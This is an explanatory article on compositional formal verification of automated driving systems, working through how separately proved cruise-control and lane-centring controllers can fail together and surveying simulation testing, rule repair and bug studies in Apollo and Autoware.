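# Compositional verification of autonomous driving systems built from interacting controllers

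## What controllers does an automated car contain, and what does it mean to verify them?

Compositional verification of automated driving is a branch of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program or machine can and cannot do. It deals with cars that several controllers drive at once. One may set the speed, another the steering, and a third may choose when to change lanes. Engineers can often prove a single controller safe, but a proof about the cruise control does not cover what the steering does at the same time. Researchers therefore try to build a proof about the whole vehicle, either from proofs about its parts or from a simplified model of all the parts together.

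### From the sensors to the wheels and back

Current automated cars mostly use modular software. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from sensing through perception, planning and control to actuation, with many smaller services behind each stage. Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) supply raw data, which the perception layer turns into a model of the free road, the other vehicles and their speeds. A decision-making layer predicts what other road users will do and chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the car ahead or overtaking it. The planning layer computes a trajectory for that manoeuvre, and the control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A component is any part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and behaviour, from a whole layer down to a single cruise controller. *End-to-End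 Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) contrasts the modular design with the end-to-end network, a single learned model that maps sensor data straight to driving commands. Such a network has no separate components to verify one at a time.

Autoware, an open-source driving platform widely used for research and on real vehicles, illustrates the lower layers. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, describes its control layer. The planner supplies a trajectory as a list of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed. The lateral controller computes a steering angle that bends the car's path towards a waypoint, and the longitudinal controller computes an acceleration that brings the car to the target speed. Each controller picks its waypoint independently, so the two may pick different ones. By default they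 issue new commands every 0.03 seconds. They then use the car's new position, heading and speed to correct their next commands. This is the inner feedback loop; an outer loop runs from the vehicle back through perception and planning.

The two controllers compute their commands separately, but they move the same car, so every speed command alters the effect of the steering command. In the bicycle model, a standard simplification that merges the left and right wheels, the heading changes at the rate (v/L)·tan δ, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. The lateral controller sets δ, while the longitudinal controller changes v through the acceleration. At the same steering angle, a car travelling at 20 metres per second turns twice as fast as it does at 10, and its sideways acceleration, v²·tan δ/L, is four times as high. This pairing of controllers is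 common. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, place most cars on the market at level 2 of the industry's scale from 0 to 5. At that level, the car assists the driver with lane keeping and with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or keeps its distance from a slower car ahead, but the driver must still supervise both.

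Other components share an actuator. Cruise control and emergency braking both command the brakes, so the car needs a rule for which command takes precedence. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Vakili, Singh and colleagues, presents a cruise controller that works down to a standstill. Its ordinary mode first sets an acceleration, then a safety-critical mode replaces that value with full braking if the gap to the car ahead has become too small. The designers could fix this order because they wrote both modes. In a production car, however, Burgio and colleagues point out that the components often come from different and sometimes competing companies, which may not disclose how their products work.

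Sensors also link the controllers. The cruise controller and the planner both need the distance and speed of the car ahead, so an error in the common model of the surroundings affects both at once. Kapse mentions a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Dependencies can also be circular. Ullrich and colleagues note that planners increasingly let the prediction of other drivers depend on the car's own plan, which in turn depends on the prediction. Engineers can secure modules one by one as long as each meets its specification at a fixed interface, but Ullrich and colleagues judge that this practice reaches its limits once the dependencies become circular.

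### What a proof covers

A formal verification claim consists of a model of the system, a property in mathematical notation, and an argument that the model has the property. The argument may be a proof that a person and a theorem prover construct from logical rules, or an exhaustive search in which a program called a model checker visits every state the model can reach. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the models in both cases as abstractions specific to the property, so a model for proving that no collisions occur can leave out the headlights.

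A test covers one run. Closing in on a slower car at 30 metres per second does not show for certain what would happen at 31, or if the car ahead braked half a second later. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, distinguishes verification from testing by its aim of being exhaustive. For example, the cruise control proof by Vakili and colleagues holds for every combination of speeds and gap that meets its starting condition. The proof represents braking power and reaction delay as symbols, so it applies to cars with different values of each.

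Such a proof establishes a fact about the model. Sifakis asks for faithful models, meaning that whatever holds of the real system also holds of the model. A safety proof needs the converse, that whatever holds of the model also holds of the car. Much of the theory concerns when that inference is valid, and it uses a small set of terms.

A car under computer control is a hybrid system, one that combines discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. A cruise controller, for example, picks a new acceleration at separate instants, and between them the car moves according to the laws of mechanics. Differential dynamic logic is a notation for such systems. The expression (ctrl; plant)* stands for a control step followed by a period of motion, repeated any number of times. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one.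 KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic.

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it holds in every reachable state. "The cars have not collided" is what a cruise controller has to ensure, but it is too weak to serve as an invariant. A car one metre behind a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second satisfies it and will violate it a moment later. Vakili and colleagues use a stronger condition, together with the requirement that neither car moves backwards:

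v² − u² < 2·B·d

Here v is the speed of the following car, u the speed of the leader, B the strongest possible braking and d the gap. Dividing the left side by 2B gives the difference between the two stopping distances. If B is 8 metres per second squared, a car at 30 metres per second behind one at 20 needs a gap of more than (900 − 400)/16 = 31.25 metres.

Full braking preserves the condition, as a short calculation shows. Let the slack be s = 2Bd − v² + u². While the follower brakes at B and the leader has acceleration a, the slack changes at the rate 2B(u − v) + 2Bv + 2ua, which simplifies to 2u(B + a). The leader cannot brake harder than B, so the rate is never negative and the slack never shrinks. Because the controller reacts with a delay, it has to start braking a little earlier. For a delay of 0.1 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the formula that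 Vakili and colleagues use adds a margin of about 3.8 metres. With that margin, they proved freedom from collision in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Their theorem leaves the steering to the driver and gives both cars the same maximum braking, so it does not cover a loaded van behind a sports car that can brake harder.

### Running components together

Parallel composition, written A || B, models components running together. Each of its states pairs a state of A with a state of B. Vakili and colleagues write host || leader for the following car and the car ahead. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives the example of two traffic lights at a road crossing. Each alternates between red and green, and they synchronise so that one turns green exactly when the other turns red. If a designer starts both on red, neither can ever change, so the lights are never green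 together but no car can cross.

The crossing satisfies a safety property, which rules out something bad, but fails a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. According to Henzinger (2012), every safety violation has a finite witness, such as a recording that ends in a crash, but no liveness violation does, because the light could still change however long it has been red.

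An over-approximation is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. In the model of Vakili and colleagues, the car may take any acceleration between full braking and full throttle as long as the gap is large enough. Its runs therefore include those of every cruise controller that stays within this range and brakes fully when the gap becomes critical. If no run of the model ends in a collision, no run of such a controller does either. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses this inference as an axiom: if every outcome of program α is also an outcome of program β, then [β]φ implies [α]φ.

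Claims that something eventually happens do not carry over from the wider model to the controller in this way. Some sequence of accelerations takes the free-choosing car to its destination, but a controller that always brakes also stays within the permitted range and never gets there. The claim that some run arrives carries over in the opposite direction, from the narrower model to the wider one, as *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) notes. The stronger claim that every run arrives can also fail to carry over to the controller. A real controller that freezes halfway produces only partial runs, which the wider model allows as beginnings of longer ones, so the claim may be true of the wider model and false of the controller. Baier and Katoen avoid the problem by assuming that runs never end, and suggest checking for deadlocks before anything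 else.

Ishii measured how closely a model of this kind fits working software. The model allows any path curvature and acceleration within set limits. In KeYmaera X, Ishii proved that the car stays in a strip around the arc to its waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is close to the waypoint. Autoware then drove 163 simulated tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, and a script checked about 2,700 stretches of the recordings against the model's limits. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 83.9 per cent of the stretches met them, falling to 77.3 per cent in a simulator with more detailed physics. The theorem does not apply to the other stretches, where either the starting condition failed or the software left the limits on the way.

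In the Autoware simulations, the car also reached its waypoint in every stretch where it kept to the limits. The theorem does not guarantee this, because its liveness half shows only that some sequence of accelerations reaches the waypoint.

### Too many combinations

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as components are added. A state of the composition contains one state of each component, so the counts multiply, a problem known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each give 10^10 combinations, which a checker that visits a million states per second needs nearly three hours to cover. Five more such components raise the total to 10^15 and the time to about 32 years. Many combinations may be unreachable, which reduces the number to check, but ten states is very few for a component. Speed alone, in steps of 0.1 metres per second up to 50, takes about 500 values.

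The tools therefore specialise. KeYmaera X handles motion, using formulas instead of listing states. Uppaal and AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) are model checkers. Uppaal checks real-time requirements, such as a deadline for finishing a manoeuvre, and AJPF checks the discrete choices of a decision-making program. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes earlier work on platoons, columns of vehicles that follow one another automatically, in which researchers checked the decisions with AJPF and the timing with Uppaal. Rodin is a tool for Event-B, a method in which engineers start from an abstract model and add detail in steps called refinements. Rodin generates the formulas they must prove at each step.

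There are two ways to reduce the effort of proving a property of the whole car. The first is to divide the system into components, prove each one safe under an assumption about its surroundings (a contract), and infer the car's safety from the results. Burgio and colleagues warn that such assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice, and Sifakis wrote in 2018 that intensive research had not produced a way to automate this inference with a reasonable amount of computation. The second is to keep every component and connection in one model and simplify the details until a checker can search it. Burgio and colleagues also warn that this simplification can overlook critical behaviour. A genuine over-approximation cannot miss a collision, but it can add collisions that no real car would have, and the engineer then has to work out which ones could really happen.

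## How can two controllers that are each proved safe be unsafe together?

An interaction failure is a violation of a system requirement that occurs even though every component meets its own specification. Suppose that controller A preserves an invariant I, controller B preserves an invariant J, and neither changes the other's variables. Then A's steps leave J intact, B's steps leave I intact, and the composition A || B satisfies both invariants. But the car must also satisfy some requirement R, which may not follow from I and J. When R involves variables of both controllers, as it often does, an engineer who models only one of them cannot write it down.

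Two published models show how this happens. *Cruise Control in Hybrid Event-B* (Banach and Butler, 2013) models a controller that holds a speed chosen by the driver, and *A Hybrid Event-B Study of Lane Centering* (Banach and Butler, 2014) models one that steers the car towards the middle of its lane. Both papers use an extension of Event-B with continuous motion, and both refine a diagram of modes into differential equations. In the later paper, Banach and Butler note that in reality lane centring works only while adaptive cruise control controls the speed, but they neglect this coupling for simplicity.

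*From requirement document to formal modelling* (Yeganefard, 2014) also treats cruise control and lane centring as separate examples, so the combination below is this report's own. It uses the plain cruise controller of 2013 instead of an adaptive one.

### The two controllers

The cruise controller has a mode, which is off, on or suspended, and a flag that records whether the driver has set a speed. Only four of the six combinations are reachable: off without a set speed, on without one, on with one, and suspended with one. An invariant rules out a set speed while the controller is off, and the controller is never suspended without a set speed because pressing the accelerator suspends it only when it is already holding one. Releasing the accelerator resumes control. Pressing the brake or clutch switches the controller off and clears the flag, because the designers treat braking as a sign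 of a possible hazard.

While the controller holds a set speed, it sets the car's acceleration to −C·(v − v_set), where C is a positive constant. The difference between the actual and the set speed then shrinks in proportion to e^(−Ct), so a car that starts within the tolerance stays within it. Hybrid Event-B had no proof tool of its own at the time, so Banach and Butler checked a discrete version of the cruise model with Rodin and reasoned informally about the continuous part.

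Lane centring has five modes: off, standby, active, override and error. The driver switches it on, which puts it in standby, and then asks it to take over. It becomes active only if the car's deviation d from the lane centre is below a limit Δd and the steering angle θ is within Δθ of a target angle θ_T. A separate path generator computes the target angle from camera images and the car's motion. In active mode, the steering angle changes at the rate −C(θ − θ_T) − K·d, where C and K are constants specific to lane centring. This turns the wheel towards the target angle and the car towards the lane centre. The driver can override lane centring by switching on the indicator or by pushing the wheel harder than a threshold.

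Banach and Butler could not prove that the car would stay within both tolerances while the controller steers, because the road may bend in ways the model's equations do not predict. They added an event that beeps and switches lane centring off as soon as the car exceeds either tolerance. Then "if lane centring is active, the car is within both tolerances" holds in every state. This specification is correct for a driver assistance system but weak, because the controller can always satisfy it by returning control to the driver.

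### Steering without a set speed

The neglected coupling gives the whole car a requirement that steering be active only while cruise control holds a set speed. Yeganefard and Butler give a similar rule in *Control Systems*, an earlier requirements document for lane centring, where lane centring is not available unless adaptive cruise control is active. They also list the status of the cruise control among the things that lane centring has to monitor. The 2014 model simplifies their design and has no input for that status.

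Four cruise states and five lane-centring modes make 20 combinations. No event in either controller depends on the other's state, so the driver can put cruise control into any of its states and then lane centring into any of its modes, which makes all 20 reachable. The requirement fails in three of them, those where lane centring is active while cruise control is off, on without a set speed, or suspended. In each of the three, both controllers are in states that are legal on their own.

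Under Yeganefard and Butler's wording, all three combinations violate the rule, because they list "active" and "suspend" as different modes of a cruise controller. An engineer might dispute the suspended case, since a driver who briefly presses the accelerator to pass a lorry may well want the steering to continue. If the rule is read to allow this, only two combinations violate it.

The obvious repair, adding a guard (a condition that must hold before an event can occur), can fail. Suppose lane centring can take over from standby only if cruise control holds a set speed. The following run satisfies this guard but still violates the requirement.

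| Step | What the driver does | Cruise control | Lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the car | Off | Off |
| 1 | Switches cruise control on | On, no set speed | Off |
| 2 | Sets a speed | On, set speed | Off |
| 3 | Switches lane centring on | On, set speed | Standby |
| 4 | Engages it with the car aligned | On, set speed | Active |
| 5 | Brakes | Off | Active |

The guard holds at step 4, but nothing checks it again at step 5, so all three bad states are still reachable. If the driver presses the accelerator at step 5 instead of the brake, cruise control is suspended while the steering stays active. If the driver brakes and then switches cruise control back on, it is on without a set speed while the steering is still active.

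Lane centring can also return to the active mode in other ways. Suppose the driver swerves around debris, which puts lane centring in override, and brakes at the same time, which switches cruise control off. Once the driver relaxes the grip and the car is within the tolerances, lane centring automatically resumes steering. It also resumes when the driver switches the indicator off after a lane change.

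A complete repair has to change six events, three in each model. Starting to steer, resuming after the indicator and resuming after a push on the wheel must all check the cruise state. The off switch, the accelerator and the brake or clutch must all take lane centring out of active mode at the same instant as they stop the car holding its speed. The requirement is then an invariant, because it holds when both controllers are off and no event can break it. The three bad combinations can no longer be reached, while the 17 good ones still can.

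This invariant cannot be expressed in either model alone because it uses variables from both. Banach and Butler met the same problem in their lane-centring study, where the statement about the tolerances uses the steering angle, which belongs to the controller, and the target angle and deviation, which belong to its interface with the path generator. They point out that the common workaround of writing "there is some value of the missing variable for which the condition holds" fails, because it does not constrain the variable's current value. In the combined car, "there is a cruise state with a set speed" is always true, including at step 5 of the table.

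The repaired car meets the requirement but may be more dangerous. A driver who brakes in a bend with one hand resting on the wheel would lose steering assistance at that moment. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist with speed and steering together, requires a system to end its assistance in a controllable way when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and to reduce its assistance gradually after a failure if that is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle rules, the regulation entered into force on 22 September 2024, and the United Nations (2025) has since circulated amendments. To satisfy such a rule, lane centring would need a sixth mode in which the steering fades out over a fixed time. The product would grow to 24 states, and the requirement would have to permit steering without cruise control during the fade.

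### A bend at the set speed

Suppose now that the modes agree. Cruise control holds 33 metres per second (about 119 kilometres per hour), lane centring is active, and the car enters a bend with a radius of 300 metres. A car following a circle of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, which here is 33²/300 = 3.63 metres per second squared.

The cruise model has one continuous variable, the speed, and none for the curvature of the road, so its proof holds in this bend just as it does on a straight. The lane-centring model has no speed variable. Banach and Butler assume that as long as the path generator supplies a target angle and reports no error, the car can safely follow it "at its current velocity", but neither controller is responsible for making that assumption true.

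Their model does put a fixed limit on the steering angle, but this doesn't limit the sideways acceleration that the tyres have to supply, so it is the wrong quantity to limit. In the bicycle model, the angle δ that follows a bend satisfies tan δ = L/R at any speed, where L is the wheelbase and R is the bend's radius. With a 2.7-metre wheelbase, the 300-metre bend takes about 0.52 degrees at both 20 and 33 metres per second, but the sideways acceleration rises from 1.33 to 3.63 metres per second squared.

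Suppose also that the steering controller never asks for more than 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. This limit is realistic, because under UN Regulation 171 the manufacturer states the sideways acceleration up to which the car will keep its lane, and for cars this value may not exceed 3. With this limit, the car turns less sharply than the road, and the shortfall of 0.63 metres per second squared makes it drift towards the outside of the bend. If it starts in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, it drifts ½ · 0.63 · t² metres in t seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has a margin of 0.8 metres on each side, which it uses up in √(2 · 0.8/0.63) ≈ 1.6 seconds, after travelling a little over 50 metres.

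The cruise controller meets its specification throughout, because the car is doing exactly 33. The steering controller also meets its own. At the limit of 3 metres per second squared, the steering angle is only about 0.09 degrees short of the target, so unless Δθ is that small, the alarm depends on the drift. With Δd at 0.4 metres, the controller beeps and switches off after about 1.1 seconds. The driver then has half a second to take over if the wheel stays where it was. However, once lane centring is off, the model lets the steering angle take any value within its fixed limit. If the wheel went straight back to the centre, the car would reach the lane marking in about 0.3 seconds. By contrast, Regulation 171 says a real system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support when it reaches its limits and must keep assisting as far as it can.

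Changing the steering alone is unlikely to fix the failure, because the steering is already at its permitted limit. The bend requires exactly that limit, 3 metres per second squared, at 30 metres per second, so the cruise controller has to slow the car from 33 to 30 metres per second. At a gentle 1 metre per second squared, this takes 3 seconds and about 95 metres, so the controller needs information about the bend at least that far ahead. Braking only from the entrance to the bend is often too late. If the car brakes there at 2 metres per second squared, with the steering at its limit throughout, it drifts about 0.95 metres before it starts to come back, and by then it has crossed the line. Regulation 171 accordingly requires the combined system to be able to adapt the speed to the curvature of the road.

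Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed both controllers to be safe when they run together under restricted conditions. In their worked example, the steering guarantee holds for speeds from 15 to 30 metres per second and for roads whose direction changes by at most 0.1 radians per second as the car drives along them. A car travelling at 33 metres per second on a 300-metre radius is outside both limits, because the road's direction changes by 33/300 = 0.11 radians per second. At 30 metres per second it would be just inside them. The rate of change is speed divided by radius, so whether the car meets that limit depends on the cruise controller as well as the road.

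### Causes of interaction failure

Interaction failures arise in five main ways, and a single failure can combine several of them.

The easiest case to picture is two controllers sending conflicting commands to the same actuator. A child runs into the road while cruise control is on. The cruise controller commands a slight acceleration to hold its speed, and the emergency braking system commands full braking. Suppose the brakes and engine follow whichever command arrived last, and the cruise controller sends one every 20 milliseconds while the emergency system sends one every 100. The car then brakes for at most a fifth of the time, although each controller has issued the correct command for its own task. Regulation 171 resolves this conflict by prohibiting an active assistance system from suppressing an emergency braking system that has intervened. It also prohibits any other system from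 providing sustained control of speed and steering alongside the assistance system. The priority is less strict for steering, where the assistance system may suppress emergency functions as far as the regulations for those functions allow.

The driver can also compete with a controller for an actuator. In the lane-centring model, pushing the wheel harder than a set threshold overrides the controller, which resumes only when the push falls below a second, lower threshold. Banach and Butler set the two thresholds apart so that the mode does not switch back and forth when the push hovers around one value. Until the push exceeds the upper threshold, driver and controller both turn the wheel. A driver steering gently around a cyclist may not push hard enough to override the controller, which meanwhile steers back towards the middle of the lane.

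Controllers with separate actuators still interfere through the car's motion. This can happen without any change in the road or any new steering command. Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control follows a lorry through the 300-metre bend at 25 metres per second, which requires a sideways acceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. The lorry leaves at an exit, and with the lane ahead clear, the cruise controller accelerates towards its set speed of 33 metres per second. As the car passes 30 metres per second, the steering reaches its limit and the car starts to drift.

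Steering also affects speed. In the equations that Xu and colleagues use, the car's forward acceleration includes the product of its sideways velocity and its rate of turn. They limit these to 1 metre per second and 0.3 radians per second, so the product can reach 0.3 metres per second squared. Their cruise controller may brake at up to a quarter of gravity, about 2.45 metres per second squared, so a design that ignored steering could overestimate its braking by up to an eighth of that. They subtract this worst case from the braking that their cruise controller may rely on.

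Two controllers can disagree about modes without any programming error if their specifications, each sensible, treat the brake pedal differently. In the cruise control requirements that Yeganefard and Butler cite, pressing the brake suspends speed control, whereas in the 2013 model it switches the controller off. A supplier might build lane centring to match the first design, so that steering pauses when the driver brakes and waits for the cruise controller to resume. The car maker might then combine it with a cruise controller of the second design, which never resumes after braking because it is off. Suppose the driver brakes for a merging car, switches cruise control on again and sets a new speed. The car holds that speed but steering stays paused, and the driver may assume the car is steering too.

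The two descriptions of lane centring also differ on how it resumes after the driver overrides it. Yeganefard and Butler require the driver to press a resume button. In the 2014 model, the controller resumes when the driver switches the indicator off or eases their push on the wheel. A driver used to the button would not expect the wheel to start moving by itself. UN Regulation 171 addresses such confusion in part. When a driver switches the assistance system off, the regulation forbids an automatic change to any other system that continuously controls speed or steering.

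Delays in the messages that synchronize components can make a system unsafe. According to Yeganefard and Butler, pedals and indicators in a car usually broadcast over a shared network, the CAN bus, to every controller that needs them. A button made for one controller usually reaches it over a different network, the LIN bus, so messages about a driver's actions can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose braking suspends a cruise controller and a resume button reactivates it. The driver presses resume, sees a queue ahead and brakes at once. If the brake message arrives first, it has no effect because the controller is already suspended. The resume message then reactivates the controller, which starts to accelerate the car while the driver is braking. The 2013 design avoids this problem because it has no resume button and braking always leaves the controller off.

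The modelling language can hide such a delay. In ordinary Event-B, an event whose guard holds may occur but does not have to. Banach and Butler explain that modellers therefore add flags to stop later events from overtaking the earlier ones they depend on. Hybrid Event-B lets continuously changing values pass between components instantaneously, which makes many of these flags unnecessary but also leaves out the network delay of a real car. However, it does not allow one discrete event to trigger another at the same instant. If lane centring had its own event for switching off as soon as cruise control ends, that event could occur only some time after the brake event, and in the interval the steering would be active without a set speed. If the interval were a tenth of a second, a car at 33 metres per second would travel 3.3 metres. Only a single event that changes both controllers satisfies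 the requirement as it stands.

The last cause is an assumption that nobody wrote down as a condition. The cruise model assumes a straight road only because it has no variable for a bend, so none of its formulas state the assumption. The lane-centring paper does state its assumption about the current velocity, but only in prose, where no proof depends on it and no tool can compare it with what the cruise controller does. Grip is often assumed in the same way. In the bend above, the steering could deliver a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. On packed snow with grip for only 2, the highest speed at which the car can hold the 300-metre bend falls from 30 to √(2 · 300) ≈ 24.5 metres per second, and a cruise controller set to 28 from a dry-road calculation would take the car out of its lane. Regulation 171 acknowledges that bad weather, other tyres or a sloping road may put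 the stated sideways acceleration out of reach. It also requires manufacturers to document any limit that the system cannot detect itself, and to justify why the system remains safe beyond that limit.

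## What interaction failures have tests and road accidents revealed?

The best-documented interaction failures in driving software come from simulators, where engineers can run a scene with all the components and then repeat it with only one to see whether the combination caused the failure. A road crash happens only once, so investigators have to use the car's logs to reconstruct what each component did.

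### Searching for conflicts between four components

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, tested two versions of a driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. Both contain four components. Cruise control follows the car ahead, traffic sign recognition obeys stop signs and speed limits, pedestrian protection brakes for people, and automated emergency braking brakes for other obstacles. All four command the brakes and the throttle, and the first two also steer. At every time step, an integration component decides which component's command reaches each actuator. IEE's engineers had written a different set of priority rules for each version to settle the conflicts they knew of.

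The software ran as a set of executable models in PreScan, a physics-based simulator. Each test puts the car behind another car, with a pedestrian about to cross and one traffic sign ahead. The search can vary the starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction, the sign's position and the fog density. The car fails if it hits the pedestrian or the car ahead, does not keep a safe distance, never slows below 5 kilometres per hour for a stop sign, or exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 kilometres per hour.

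One simulation can take several minutes, so random trials would waste most of the computing time. The search therefore scores each test by how close it comes to an interaction failure and creates new tests from the best ones. It has a separate target for every combination of a safety requirement and a branch in the integration component's code. A test's score for each target ranges from 3 down to 0. A score above 2 means the branch has not run. Between 2 and 1, the branch has run, but the integration component has not yet replaced the responsible component's command with a less safe one, for example by braking more gently than pedestrian protection commanded. Between 1 and 0, it has done so, and the score measures how near the car came to breaking the requirement, reaching 0 when the car breaks it.

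Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this score with two simpler ones. They ran each search 20 times on each version, with each run lasting 12 hours, which took 60 days of computing in total. The table gives the average number of interaction failures per run.

| What the search rewards | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Running every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
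| The same, plus unsafe replacement of commands | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the integration component, including the search that averaged 0.4 failures. Full branch coverage, a common target in software testing, is therefore weak evidence that the priority rules resolve conflicts safely.

A test counted as an interaction failure only if the car broke a requirement with all four components running but met it when the responsible component drove alone. This shows that the component behaves correctly in one scene, whereas a proof would need it to meet its specification in all of them. IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures. They agreed that conflicts between components had caused all four, had not known about any of them, and saw how to change the rules. Because the search is designed to find failures, its averages don't show how often a driver would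 encounter such a scene. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a similar search to scenes with several automated cars, where the interaction is between vehicles instead of inside one.

### Repairing the priority rules

Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, tried to correct such rules automatically. Their two industrial systems have the same four components and 204 priority rules each. When a rule applies, it keeps later ones from taking effect. In one failure, the car follows a faster car past a sign that limits the speed to 50. The rule that activates cruise control when the car ahead is faster comes before the rule for speed signs, so the car never slows down. Both features work correctly, but the command from traffic sign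 recognition doesn't reach the brakes.

The repair program, ARIEL, starts from the rules that were active when each failure occurred and gives more weight to severe failures. It then changes thresholds, reverses comparisons or reorders rules, and reruns the tests. It keeps a partial repair unless it has another that is at least as good on every requirement and better on one. For the speed sign, ARIEL swapped the two rules and made the sign rule apply from further away, so the car has room to slow down.

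The first system failed four of its nine tests, and the second failed two of its seven. In all 20 runs on each system, ARIEL found rules that passed every test, after an average of five hours on the first and eleven on the second. The three alternative methods had 16 hours. Making one random change at a time never fixed all the failures. Making several random changes at once succeeded in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. A standard genetic algorithm never succeeded. It had to evaluate ten candidate repairs in each round, at 20 to 30 minutes each, so no run got beyond two rounds.

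Before they saw ARIEL's repairs, the engineers almost always proposed adding a new rule for each failure. They came to prefer ARIEL's changes, because a longer list is harder to maintain and a new rule can introduce new faults. But ARIEL cannot add rules, so it cannot fix a failure caused by a missing one. Passing nine tests also does not show how the 204 rules behave in other scenes. The tests cover every branch of the rules, but the 2018 experiment showed that such coverage guarantees little. Exhaustive search was not an alternative, since the 2018 paper describes models of this kind as generally unsuitable for model checking, partly because of their size.

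Both studies place the fault in the integration component, which has no specification of its own apart from the requirements on the whole car. If the engineers gave it one, such as "never weaken a braking command while a pedestrian is within stopping distance", some of these interaction failures would count as faults of a single component, even though the car would behave exactly as before. Whether a failure counts as an interaction failure therefore depends partly on how much the engineers specified.

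### Faults between components in Apollo and Autoware

Researchers have also found faults of this kind in Autoware and in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a run in which a car driven by Apollo stops near a stop sign and never drives on. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. The car fails to change lanes before a right turn, so the software requests a new route. Rerouting clears the planning history, and the planner switches from its stop-sign mode to ordinary lane following, which cannot handle the wall. The paper classes this as a decision error because a condition in the stop-sign logic is wrong, but the car gets stuck only when rerouting interrupts the stop.

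A second conflict in Apollo is between two of its own rules. Apollo forbids all lane changes near junctions, but according to its documentation, a car that has stood still for a long time should reroute and leave the roadway. A car stuck near a junction may need the lane change that the first rule forbids. Neither fault causes a collision, so a proof of collision freedom would not rule out either. They are liveness failures, like the two traffic lights that both start on red.

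*Txt2Sce* (2025) traced a failure in Autoware to a mismatch between two planners. If the car starts in the opposite lane, the global planner, which computes the route, produces several straight paths. The path identifiers in the local planner, which plans the next stretch, then no longer match, and the car never sets off. In some other runs, the car failed to start although a valid path existed. *Txt2Sce* attributes this to the order in which Autoware's programs launch and to poor coordination between planning and control.

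Other failures only look like interaction failures. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) analyses an Apollo bug in which the car stays behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it has room to overtake. The planner's behaviour is reasonable given the forecast that the vehicle will get in the way, but the forecast is wrong. The fault is therefore in the prediction component, although the symptom appears in the planner.

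Bug reports give a broader picture, but they mix these two kinds of failure. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes. Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven robot systems and found that failures often involve several communicating components even when the repair changes only one file. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) counts 50 sub-modules in Apollo's planner and 51 in Autoware's, and links the planners' many bugs to the parts that plan the path, speed and obstacle avoidance, which frequently interact.

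### A component's score and the car's driving

Engineers usually test a component on its own. They usually grade one that predicts how other road users will move by the distance between its predicted paths and the actual paths in recorded traffic. This is an open-loop test, because nothing acts on the predictions. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested predictors in a closed loop, where a planner uses each prediction and the car's movement changes what it meets next. They chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, in which the car and another road user would reach the same point at almost the same time. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

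The experiment paired each predictor with two planners. One relies on the single most probable prediction, while the other prepares contingency plans for several possible movements. One predictor was perfect because it read the other road users' movements from the recording. Even with this predictor, the car caused collisions in six of the 50 scenes (12 per cent) when it used the simpler planner, and in one when it used the contingency planner. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

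The ranking of the predictors also changed. Wayformer was the most accurate in the open-loop test, but with the contingency planner it led to three collisions. MTR-Mini, a reduced version of another model, ranked only fifth for accuracy but led to one collision and had the best overall driving score of the learned predictors. A difference of two collisions is too small to settle which is better. The results for the two Autobot models are more informative. With the simpler planner, they had by far the lowest driving scores, and their forecasts also changed most from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that this instability forces the planner to keep replanning, which makes the driving jerky. The open-loop test does not detect the instability because it grades each forecast separately.

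*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for complete driving systems. The rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. The negative sign is expected, since lower error should go with a higher score, but with so few systems a correlation of this size could easily be chance. A simulation-based open-loop score ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test, with a correlation of 0.90. Open-loop testing can therefore be useful if it measures the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from a recorded path.

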